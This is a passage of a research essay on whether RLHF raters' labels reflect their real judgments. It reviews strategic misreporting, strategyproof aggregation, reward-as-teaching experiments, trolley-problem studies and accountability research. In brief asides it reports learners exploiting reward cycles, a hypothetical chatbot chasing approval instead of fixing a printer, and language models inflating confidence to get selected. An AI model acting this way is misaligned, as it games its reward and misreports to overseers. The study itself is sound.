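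The formula also leaves out the effort of working out which reply is better. Suppose that reading both replies to the end takes a minute, which the rater values at 30 cents, and would change her choice one time in five. Getting the chatbot to give the better answer is worth $1,000 to her, but her label has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding which answer it gives. The expected benefit of reading to the end is therefore 1/5 × 1/10,000 × $1,000, or 2 cents, so she skips it. A small p gives her a reason to form her opinion less carefully, even though it gives her no reason to misreport it. Carson and colleagues looked for something similar in the ticket-stub votes. Choices were more scattered when the vote was imaginary, but no more scattered when it had a 20% chance of counting than when it was certain to count. They warn that this may not hold for harder questions, and comparing two long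 medical replies is harder than deciding whether to buy a souvenir.

The most serious complication is the rater's job. Let w be what her continued work is worth to her, and let mA and mB be her chances of keeping it if she chooses A or B. Then

expected gain from choosing A = p(uA − uB) + w(mA − mB)

Suppose she thinks the direct reply, B, is better by the same $1,000, again with a one in 10,000 chance of deciding. Choosing A then costs her 10 cents on average. But if her work is worth $2,000 to her and she thinks A raises her chance of keeping it by a tenth of a percentage point, choosing A also gains her $2 on average, so she will choose A. Carson and colleagues make the general point that when an answer can influence a second outcome, it will reflect the person's preferences about both. Raters may therefore care a great deal about a label's consequences without revealing which reply they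 prefer. The label reveals that preference only if it affects the chatbot's behaviour and the company's checks don't favour a different answer.

Some survey remedies could help here, though a budget reminder would be pointless. A company could tell raters truthfully how it will use their labels and then ask, as Vossler and colleagues did, whether they believed it. In their review, Haghani and colleagues mention telling respondents how many others are taking part, to discourage tactical answers, but this might backfire with raters by persuading them that their own labels don't matter. For choices that involve no money, Haghani and colleagues suggest comparing imaginary choices with a more realistic experience, such as a driving simulator. The equivalent for a chatbot might be to have raters compare replies to questions they need answered themselves.

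When people vote on several projects, Vossler and colleagues' proof requires that each vote affect the chances of only one of them. RLHF cannot easily meet this condition, because a label on an answer about ibuprofen can also affect answers about sleeping tablets. A rater who understands this might do better by choosing the reply that sets the more useful precedent, even if it is the worse answer to the current question.

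The Quebec experiment gives some idea of how often people reason this way. Vossler and colleagues asked participants whether they had considered how others were likely to vote, and treated a yes as a sign of tactical voting. Thirteen of the 52 people who might have to pay but didn't know how the researchers would choose a project said yes. Only one of the 55 people who would not have to pay said yes. Vossler and colleagues suspect that most people couldn't see how to gain from a tactical vote when it was so unclear how the survey would affect policy.

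## Third view: known consequences turn a judgment into an attempt to steer

Some people who voted on tree-planting in Quebec considered how others would vote. According to the third view, raters who know what their labels are for will look ahead in the same way and choose the reply that will make the chatbot behave as they want.

A rater could try to steer the chatbot by strategically misreporting her judgment. She could also treat the chatbot as a pupil and choose a reply to encourage it, as a parent praises a child's clumsy first attempt, without meaning to deceive anyone. The support for misreporting is mostly mathematical, while the support for teaching comes from experiments.

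### Why averages reward exaggeration

Suppose three raters set a chatbot's level of caution on a scale from 0 to 10. Two want 3 and the third wants 6. If all three are honest and the company averages their answers, it gets (3 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 4. If the third rater reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.33, which is closer to the 6 she wants. The other two can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the average to 3.33. None of the three can then move the average closer to the level she wants by changing her own answer, but the company has recorded 0, 0 and 10 for people who want 3, 3 and 6.

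If the company uses the median, the middle answer, the result is 3 whether the third rater reports 6 or 10. The other two already have what they want, so nobody gains by lying. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how much more caution the third rater wants.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a similar example of a user who rates a reply 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards her real opinion. They also mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, and interpret this as an attempt to gain influence.

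A rater who can only choose between two replies can't report a 10, but she can lie about other pairs. Suppose five raters compare three replies about ibuprofen: the cautious one, the direct one, and a flat refusal to discuss medicines. Three raters prefer the cautious reply to the direct one, two prefer the direct reply, and all five like the refusal least. Each rater compares every pair, and the company ranks the replies by how many comparisons they win. A Bradley-Terry model produces the same ranking when raters compare every pair equally often.

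| Reply | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if two raters misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 6 |
| Direct | 7 | 7 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 |

In the last column, the two raters who prefer the direct reply have labelled the refusal as better than the cautious reply. They don't believe this, but it puts their favourite first. Counting wins this way amounts to a voting method called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ordinary reward models can act as a Borda count when raters differ in ways the data don't record, and that raters can then have a reason to misreport their preferences.

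### The price of making honesty pay

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a chatbot she likes better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether RLHF can be made strategyproof, and what trade-offs that would involve, in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In their model, each of k raters labels a fixed set of n pairs. How much a rater likes a reply depends on the reply's features, such as its directness and its safety:

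r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

Here φ₁ to φ_d measure the reply's d features, and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights the rater puts on them. She chooses between replies with Bradley-Terry probabilities. An honest rater labels according to her true weights, and a strategic one labels as if she had different weights. Raters care only about how the trained chatbot behaves, while the developer wants to maximize their average satisfaction.

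One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can call directness and safety. The first rater values only directness and the second only safety. The chatbot can answer in style a, which scores ½ on both features, or style b, which scores ¾ on directness and 0 on safety. With honest labels, the developer picks a, because it is worth ½ to each rater, a total of 1, while b is worth ¾ in total. But the first rater can label as if she disliked safety, with weights of 1 on directness and −1 on safety. Style a then seems worth nothing to her, so its apparent total falls to ½ and the developer picks b. Her satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to 0.

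A single strategic rater can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater pretends to care intensely about a feature that nobody values but her preferred option has in abundance. She gains very little, and everyone else loses almost everything. The case is extreme because it lets one rater claim a preference as strong as all the other raters' combined. It also applies to a method that estimates each rater's weights separately and then adds them up, whereas the usual pipeline pools all the labels.

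Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. Their proof treats each possible chatbot behavior as a candidate in an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if three or more candidates can win and the rule doesn't involve chance, the only strategyproof rule is to let one particular voter decide. Suppose there are ten voters, and the one who decides likes candidate a slightly more than b, while the other nine love b and get nothing from a. The deciding voter picks a, for a total satisfaction of about 1, although b would have given almost 10. They extend the proof to rules that involve chance.

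This is a worst case, and if raters mostly agree, letting one of them decide does little harm. But it means that a developer can't remove the incentive to lie just by finding a better formula. The developer has to give up some performance or make further assumptions about the problem.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do the latter. Their method estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. A rater can still gain by lying, because the estimates are imperfect, but the limit on her gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many labels from her would halve it. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the labels cover the chatbot's possible behaviour, the loss in average satisfaction is at most about

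√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. A developer that doubles the number of raters needs four times as many labels from each to keep the second term from growing.

The guarantee also requires that the chatbot can have any combination of features, so that making it more cautious never forces it to be less direct. That isn't true of the ibuprofen question, where the safer reply is also less direct.

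### When events show who was right

Hao and Duan's solution is to give more weight to raters who turn out to be right. In each of T rounds, which might last a week, every rater reports how likely it is that reply A is better than reply B. The developer updates the chatbot, observes which reply customers actually prefer, and adjusts each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

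where α is a small positive number. Suppose a rater thinks A has a 60% chance of proving better. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she exaggerates and reports 1, it is 0.4. Honesty therefore preserves most of her weight.

Other formulas can reward exaggeration. In a follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider a rule that gives a rater a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The rater who puts the probability at 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 if she reports honestly and 0.6 if she reports 0.8 or more.

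They prove that under their own rule, the developer's total error over T rounds exceeds that of the best single rater by an amount that grows no faster than √T. The average excess per round therefore approaches zero, though this may take many rounds. The proof in the follow-up limits the total excess to 3√(T ln N / 2) for N raters. With five raters and 100 weekly rounds, that is 0.27 per round. This guarantees nothing, because a developer who always answered 50% would have an error of only 0.25 per round. In simulations with invented preferences, the rule did much better and sorted five raters by accuracy within 100 rounds.

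The larger problem is finding out who was right. The follow-up is about questions that sensors can settle later, such as whether a road is congested. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowd work has no such check. The 2024 paper relies on customers' reactions, which show what customers like, but a patient may prefer the direct reply even if the cautious one is safer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions payment schemes, such as the "Bayesian truth serum", that can encourage honest answers to subjective questions when there is no ground truth, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

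They also object that Hao and Duan assume raters want weight for its own sake, whereas real raters would care about what the chatbot does. A rater with strong views on medicines could report honestly for a year to build up her weight, then use it when a question about medicines comes up. Hao and Duan's 2024 claim that the median encourages lying rests on a similar assumption, that each rater wants the company to pick her answer, so all of them converge on a common one. The third rater in the caution example wants a more cautious chatbot, and the median gives her no reason to lie. The 2026 paper criticises the median only for failing to favour accurate raters.

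A second incentive can weaken the effect of a scoring rule. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language models reported confidence in their answers that was 0.218 higher on average when the reports decided which of them would be selected. Scoring the reports by squared error cut the increase to 0.070.

### Labels as lessons

A rater who is teaching may not think about how the company combines labels. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared two ideas about what people do when they reward a learner. They might be offering an incentive, expecting the learner to want as much reward as possible. Or they might be sending a message, such as "that was the right step", and expecting the learner to work out what they want.

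In the experiments, a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles had to walk along a path from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right without entering a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 dogs take one step each, and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

If people praise every step towards the house and don't punish steps back severely enough, a dog that wants treats should walk back and forth forever and never go in. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one, based on their own opinions about which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would enjoy. One six-step loop led up the path, through the garden and back to the start, and earned the dog an average of 1.20 points on a scale where treats counted as 1 and a shock as −1. In a second version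 with 80 people, the results were similar whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only spoken ones.

But the message theory doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. Some people rewarded any step onto the path, even a backward one, and about as many rewarded only correct steps. Ho and colleagues suggest that the first group may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route.

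People gave smaller rewards as a dog improved. When 37 people trained a single dog that had behaved perfectly for two days, it still earned 0.67 points for the six-step loop. After seven perfect days, a dog trained by another 41 people earned 0.19 points for the loop, which was not clearly different from zero. Rewards for correct steps along the path shrank but never disappeared.

The strongest evidence comes from three further studies of 180 people each, in which a real algorithm learned from people's feedback. For a third of the people, the algorithm treated rewards as messages about the right route. For the rest, it tried to collect as much reward as it could. All the learners generally learned to stay on the path, but people were much better at getting those that treated rewards as messages into the house. Those that maximised reward often stayed outside collecting it. People could have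 stopped this by rewarding only the last step and punishing mistakes, which taught every type of learner in simulations. But they didn't reduce their rewards more for the learners that exploited them. The results were similar when the learner was a child called Alex and the feedback was praise or scolding.

*Punishment* describes related experiments in which people expected a punishment that only conveyed a message to work as well as one that imposed a loss on the wrongdoer.

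These people knew that their job was to teach, whereas raters are usually asked to judge, so the findings are most relevant to raters with training awareness. Ho and colleagues also point out that nobody can distinguish an incentive from a message when the learner makes only one choice, and a comparison of two ibuprofen replies is such a case. The difference matters more when people rate each step of a long task. A user might press thumbs-up to mean "keep going" each time a chatbot makes some progress with her broken printer. A chatbot trained to collect approval could learn to keep finding small steps instead of fixing the printer.

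Teaching could distort a single comparison in another way. Suppose the chatbot's earlier answers never mentioned kidneys. A rater might choose a clumsy reply that mentions them over a clear one that doesn't, to encourage the change. The reward model has no record of the earlier answers, so it would learn that the clumsy reply is better. Ho and colleagues didn't test this, but their participants did adjust feedback to the learner's progress, giving smaller rewards for the same steps as the dog improved.

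### One rater among thousands

One objection to the third view is that a single rater has too little influence to bother misreporting her judgment. If a company sets the level of caution by averaging 1,000 raters' answers, a rater who reports 10 instead of 6 raises it by 0.004. To lie usefully, she would also need to know how the company combines labels and roughly what other raters will say, and she seldom knows either.

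This is a good reason to doubt that many raters plan elaborate lies, such as putting a refusal above the cautious reply, but it is a weaker argument against simple exaggeration. A rater with a tiny influence has as little reason to be honest as to lie, so she may do whatever takes less effort, and always choosing the more cautious reply takes less effort than judging each pair. Raters also don't need to coordinate to shift the average. If a third of the 1,000 want 6 and each independently reports 10, while the others honestly report 3, the average rises from 4 to 5.33, just as it did with three raters.

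*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, a more recent paper by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), strengthens the reply. It shows that, in its model, ordinary RLHF affects people's welfare as if the chatbot answered each question by picking a rater at random and following her choice. Someone who supplied 0.1% of the labels on every kind of question would in effect decide one answer in a thousand. If raters always choose the reply they prefer, the method is strategyproof. For example, a rater who prefers the cautious reply but labels a refusal as better only makes the chatbot refuse more often when those are the options, which she dislikes.

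In the five-rater example, the same lie succeeded because the company always used the top-ranked reply. Training pushes a chatbot towards its highest-scoring replies, so real systems probably fall between that example and Wojtowicz and colleagues' lottery. Their result assumes that the training questions match those users later ask. It also allows mild exaggeration, since a rater who would honestly pick the direct reply 70% of the time gains a little by always picking it.

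*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that whoever assigns work to raters can steer a model even if every label is honest, because a rater's influence depends on her share of the labels on a subject.

None of this theory shows how often raters misreport to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lie about their experience or the devices they own, but they do so to get access to better-paid tasks. Experiments with bargaining games and recommender systems come closer to testing this, because participants know that an AI is learning from them.

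The reply doesn't rule out teaching. The people who rewarded the dog's every step weren't calculating their influence, and they kept doing it when the dog was failing and they believed their bonus depended on its success. Each of them had their own learner, so the experiments don't show whether people would still teach if they shared a learner with thousands of others. But if they did, having many raters would offer little protection, because a habit that 36 of 39 people share won't cancel out the way misreports can when some raters want more caution and others want less. Taking the median would also preserve the habit.

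Instead, a developer would need to change how training interprets the feedback. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two learning algorithms that treat a reward as a message. Its meaning depends on both the behaviour the trainer wants and the trainer's teaching strategy, and for some trainers, giving no feedback is also a message.

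## Whether people decide moral cases differently when someone will be affected

Someone who presses a button to redirect an electric shock decides who gets hurt, so she has no reason to misreport her judgment, as she might if she were teaching someone or casting one vote among thousands. Experiments that put people in this position can therefore help decide between the first two views, but they can't test the third. If the first view is right and people's values are settled, they should do what they said they would do, whereas many should do something else if people reveal a judgment only when something depends on it.

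### Five mice or one

Psychologists usually study such choices with trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Nearly all participants only read about the trolley and say what they think. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used a version that participants could believe was real, with mice in place of the people.

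Students at Ghent University in Belgium read ten imaginary dilemmas and rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the few for the many. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that a very painful but nonlethal shock would reach the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The shock never came, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students rated the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the same scene and said whether they would press the button.

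In the laboratory, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of the students who only read about the choice and said they would. The 95% confidence interval for this 18-point difference runs from about 7 to 29 points, so there is probably a real difference, but its size is uncertain.

The second finding, which drew more attention, was that students' answers to the ten dilemmas did not reliably predict whether they pressed the button. Among the 83 readers, each extra point of support for sacrifice in the dilemmas multiplied the odds of saying yes by 2.14, which would raise a 66% chance to 81%. In the laboratory, each point multiplied the odds of pressing by only 1.35, enough to raise 84% to 88%, and Bostyn and colleagues couldn't distinguish that from no effect. Students who had favoured sacrifice on paper did, however, press the button sooner, doubt their decision less and feel less uncomfortable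 about it. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas helps to explain moral thinking but "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

The two versions differed in more than the stakes. Students in the laboratory could see the mice, had 20 seconds to decide, and had an experimenter in the room. Any of these could have accounted for some of the 18-point difference. This matters for labelling because a rater who is told that her label will affect patients still doesn't see them. The timing also differed. The readers answered the mouse question right after ten similar ones, which probably made their answers more consistent, while the laboratory group had a week or two to forget their earlier answers.

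On average, students thought there was a 55% chance that no shock would be given, although only 12 were certain of this. According to the voting formula in the second view, a 45% chance of a real shock is more than enough. Leaving out the sceptics also didn't change the results.

### The direction depends on the harm

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, replied that they had already run real trolley problems and found the opposite. In their experiment, children at an orphanage in Uganda were due to receive donated meals. Participants could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, lost a meal.

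| Harm to redirect from five to one | Said they would | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Loss of a child's meal, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Loss of a child's meal, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

People were more willing to act than they had predicted when the choice affected mice, but less willing when it affected children's meals. In a reply to several critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) pointed out that the meals existed only because of the experiment, so every choice still left the children better off. The loss would also happen weeks later on another continent, whereas the mice were in the room. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the mouse experiment a worse guide to labelling. A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot is more like the children than the mice, because the patient is far from the rater and gets the advice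 months after the label.

Colman and colleagues also objected to the deception. Economists have banned deception from their experiments since the 1990s, partly because participants who expect to be tricked may stop believing what they are told. Many students have heard of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave fake shocks to an actor, and may have guessed that the mice were safe. Bostyn and Roets replied that belief depends on whether the set-up looks convincing, not on whether a shock is delivered. That is right for a single experiment, and they had at least measured belief, but they conceded that deception could make students more suspicious of the next experiment.

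A third objection, and the most important here, is that the students in Ghent said what they would do, not what would be right. The experiment therefore compared predictions with acts rather than two moral judgments. A rater who marks a chatbot's reply as unsafe is judging the reply, not predicting her own behaviour. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) made the related point that people judge others' moral choices far more often than they face such choices themselves.

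One experiment compared judgments of a real case, in which people could lose their winnings from a quiz, with judgments of the same case on paper. Colman and colleagues report that the judgments differed, so the gap isn't only a matter of people misjudging their own courage. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), which describes the experiment, suggests one reason to expect smaller gaps in labelling. Trolley problems are so strange that people may not think about them in the usual way, while most people have at some point wondered whether to take a painkiller.

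In another experiment, reported in *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) let participants keep money and have another person receive electric shocks, or pay to spare that person. People kept more money when the choice was real than they said they would when it was imaginary. To make the harm believable, the researchers had participants meet the person who would receive the shocks, see the room where it would happen, and feel a sample shock. They excluded anyone who expressed disbelief, and found no clear link between how strongly the rest believed the shocks were real and how much money they kept.

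In the real version, though, both the pain and the money were real. Participants may have kept more money because they cared less about the other person than they had imagined, or because they could now spend it, as in the dictator games where people gave away less once the cash was real. A rater has no such payment to keep, but she can save time by reading less. If people overstate what they would give up to protect a stranger, a rater who sincerely says she would read every medical reply to the end may not do it.

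Colman and colleagues suggest that these gaps arise because people in a calm state can't foresee how they will choose in an emotional one. Bostyn and colleagues mention inexperience and the wish to look virtuous as possible causes. The wish to look virtuous fits the money experiment well. It can also fit the mouse and meal experiments, but only if refusing to shock a mouse looked admirable to the Belgian students while rescuing five children's meals looked admirable to the British and Chinese participants. None of the three experiments tested whether participants saw those choices that way. An explanation that can account for a shift in either direction also doesn't help a company predict which way its own raters would move.

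### Predicting who will act

Whether the average decision changes is a separate question from whether hypothetical answers predict what individuals do. Everyone could become somewhat more willing to press the button, while the people who were most willing in the hypothetical case remained the most willing. The average could also stay the same while individuals changed their decisions in opposite directions.

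The mouse experiment is good evidence that the average choice changed, but weak evidence that answers to hypothetical dilemmas fail to predict what individuals do. Bostyn and colleagues found a significant link between those answers and the mouse decision among the readers but not in the laboratory, and they did not test whether the two links differed. Evans and Brandt (2019) ran that test and found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory multiplier of 1.35, which includes the readers' 2.14. Hypothetical answers may therefore predict real choices as well as they predict imagined ones.

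Bostyn and Roets accepted that the experiment was much too small to settle this. They still thought it somewhat more likely that the link was weaker in the laboratory, and maintained that even if the experiment had missed a small link, answers on paper would be of little practical use for predicting behavior. Evans and Brandt cited a review of 82 studies in which a hypothetical measure of generosity reliably predicted how people behaved in both real and imaginary social dilemmas.

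Bostyn then ran a larger experiment with human victims, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025). Its two studies had 794 participants in all. Three people wore electrodes, and two of them were about to receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could let this happen or have the third person shocked instead. The three were working with the experimenters, but the shocks were real, which removes much of the objection about deception. The participants had answered traditional dilemmas two weeks earlier, including one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten.

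This time, people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict what they did, "moderately" according to the article. Bostyn's essay *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, the result changes the 2018 conclusion, because hypothetical answers help somewhat to predict who will act, though not enough to predict any one person's choice with confidence. The new experiment doesn't retest the 18-point shift in the average, because it compared what people did with their answers to different dilemmas, not to a hypothetical version of the same shocks. Bostyn and others also repeated the mouse experiment in 2025, and Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) describes the evidence from mice as mixed.

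Participants in the human experiment faced the choice twice, and saw the first shocks delivered in between. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that a person's first decision did not predict the second. That is consistent with two thirds of people choosing the same way both times. As an invented example, suppose 80% of people redirect the shock the first time, and everyone has a 75% chance of redirecting it the second time, whatever they did before. Then about 20% switch from redirecting to not redirecting and 15% switch the other way, for a total of 35%. The share of people who redirect falls by only five points, even though their first choices don't predict their second.

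The reasons people gave help explain why their choices are hard to predict. Some thought it was worse to suffer alone than in a pair, and some wanted to leave the matter to fate. Neither reason concerns the number of victims, which trolley problems vary. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue more generally that nobody can infer how a person reasoned from whether they acted, since people can make the same choice through different reasoning or by mistake. A weak link between a dilemma about a kindergarten and a choice about electric shocks may therefore reflect the difference between the dilemmas as much as the difference in stakes.

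Dickinson used hypothetical and real dilemmas that were more alike. Online, 301 people decided whether to let a trolley destroy other participants' $1 bonuses on the main track or divert it to destroy those on a side track. They made this choice in 15 versions, knowing that one might determine real bonuses. All of them had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier. Those who had always chosen to lose the fewest lives were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to always destroy the fewest bonuses. When Dickinson counted only choices with bonuses at stake on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

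A link that lasts more than four years supports the first view, since it suggests that people's answers on paper partly reflect a lasting disposition. But the stakes were small, and destroying a dollar on a screen is less upsetting than giving a shock. Personality traits that predict moral choices in surveys can also fail to predict conduct. Dickinson found that "dark" traits such as sadism and narcissism were associated with immoral choices on paper but not with immoral choices about real bonuses. Similarly, in the mouse study by Bostyn and colleagues, students with psychopathic tendencies were more favourable to sacrifice on paper but no more likely to press the button.

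### Verdicts that count

A juror's task is closer to a rater's, because a juror decides whether someone else's conduct breaks a standard. Most research on juries uses mock jurors, who know that nobody will go to prison. A few experimenters have led some participants to believe their verdict would take effect, usually in a disciplinary case at their own university. Wilson and Donnerstein found in 1977 that students convicted more often when they believed this. Kerr, Nerenz and Herrick found little difference in 1979. Bornstein and McCabe reviewed this research in *Jurors of the Absurd?* (2005) and found few direct comparisons, with mixed results.

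A simple calculation shows why there may be no general direction to find. Let q be the juror's estimate of the chance that the accused is guilty, I the cost of convicting an innocent person, and G the cost of freeing a guilty one. Convicting is better when

q > I / (I + G)

A juror who considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict when they think the probability of guilt is above 90%. If believing that the verdict is real makes both mistakes seem ten times worse, the threshold stays at 90%. It rises to 95% if only wrongful convictions seem worse, at 19 times as bad as wrongful acquittals. The threshold falls if the juror worries more about who a guilty person might harm after an acquittal. Real consequences change verdicts only when they make one mistake seem worse relative to the other, and which mistake that is depends on the case.

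The same formula applies to a rater who must label the direct ibuprofen reply as safe or unsafe. She can wrongly pass a dangerous reply or wrongly block a useful one. She will call more replies unsafe if she pictures a patient with damaged kidneys, and fewer if she pictures someone in pain whom a chatbot has refused to help. A company that tells raters their labels matter, and illustrates this with a story about a poisoned patient, raises the stakes but also makes raters more likely to label replies unsafe.

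### What each kind of gap would mean for harm labels

If real stakes move the average, the reward model learns the wrong scores. Suppose 66% of raters choose the cautious reply when they think nothing depends on it, but 84% would choose it if they believed a patient would read it. Under the usual reward model formula, the gap between the two replies' scores would be 0.66 when it should be 1.66. The cautious reply would still score higher, but by much too little. A shift like the one among the Chinese participants, from 73% to 49%, would be worse, because it would turn a clear preference into a near tie.

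A company could correct for such a shift if it knew the size and direction, but the experiments with mice, meals and money don't provide an estimate it could use. The shift is especially likely to distort labels that mark single replies as safe or unsafe, because a uniform shift cancels out only when raters compare two replies.

A failure to predict individuals would often do less harm, because the pooled labels can stay the same even when individual raters change their answers. For example, 70 raters in 100 might choose the cautious reply in an imaginary case, and a different set of 70 might choose it when a real patient is waiting. The failure matters more if a company uses a test with imaginary cases to select raters with good judgment about safety, or gives extra weight to raters who did well on one. If test answers predict conduct only modestly, the selected raters will be only slightly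 better than the rest when their choices affect someone. It also matters more if a company fits a separate reward model to each group of users, or has only one or two people label each reply, since there are then too few raters for their individual changes to cancel out.

People's choices shifted by 11 to 24 points in the table above, which counts against the strong view that stakes don't affect moral judgments. But majorities mostly stayed on the same side, and answers to hypothetical cases gave some indication of what people later did. Both findings count against the opposite view, that people reveal their judgment only when it matters.

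### An experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments used chatbot replies. The test that could refute the first view, which randomly splits raters into two groups, would also work here if real people submitted the questions. One group's choices would decide which of two replies each person receives, while the other group would know its choices were for practice. Everything else should match, including the pay, the time limit, the description of the person asking and whether anyone is watching. Both replies would have to be medically sound, so raters would be choosing the one that serves the person better. Afterwards, the raters should report how strongly they believed their choices would count.

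The third view would also not apply if the reply went straight to a person and no model was trained on the label. The rater's choice could then affect only whether the person who asked got help, not how a model behaved in future.

Researchers would need about 1,250 raters in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a change from 70% to 75% on a single pair. They would need fewer if they averaged over many pairs, as long as they decided in advance which pairs they expect concern for the person to shift toward caution and which toward directness, and averaged each kind separately.

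Answering the question about individuals requires one more group, which would judge the same pairs twice for practice, two weeks apart. People contradict themselves even when nothing has changed. If a fifth of practice choices differ the second time, then a fifth of real choices should differ from earlier practice choices even if stakes have no effect. The mouse experiment had no such baseline, so even a larger version couldn't have separated the effect of the stakes from ordinary inconsistency.

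## Whether having to answer for a judgment makes it better

Some of the students in the mouse experiment may have pressed the button partly because an experimenter was watching. Most raters also expect someone to check their work, and companies arrange these checks because they assume people judge better when they have to answer for their judgments.

### When people think harder and when they conform

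In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that having to answer for a judgment improves it only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more carefully if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it, if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if the audience will judge how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, because agreeing is the easiest way to avoid criticism. People who have already committed themselves to an opinion look for reasons why they were right.

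Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, produced all three reactions in one experiment. They asked 325 people what they thought of four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some people knew that their answers would stay anonymous. The rest expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of these people knew nothing about their partner's views, while others knew that the partner was consistently liberal or conservative. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half afterwards.

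Trained coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, while someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. The scale for opinions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

| Expected partner | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, opinion first |
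|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts before giving an opinion, those who didn't know their partner's views had the most complex thoughts, about half a point above the anonymous group. Those who knew the partner's views changed their opinions instead, and those opinions differed by 1.12 points depending on which partner they expected. Among people who gave their opinion first, expecting to defend it made their thoughts simpler.

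The improvement was modest. The most careful group averaged 2.05, well short of 3, so even they often saw only one side of an issue. Complex thoughts also aren't necessarily accurate, and the death penalty has no agreed answer to check them against. A 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim provides better evidence on accuracy. People predicted how others had answered a personality test, and those who had to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. By contrast, Tetlock and colleagues report findings that making a judgment more important increases overconfidence. Telling raters that their labels matter may therefore have a different effect from asking them to explain their labels.

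The researchers had expected people to adopt a partner's views almost automatically, but people did so only if they had written down their thoughts first. These people seem to have imagined how the partner saw the issue and partly come to agree. When the researchers controlled for the thoughts people had listed, the shift in opinions shrank but didn't disappear. People who conform are therefore not always misreporting their views strategically. A rater who knows that the company likes caution may think of more reasons for caution and end up sincerely preferring the cautious ibuprofen reply.

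### More thought, worse predictions

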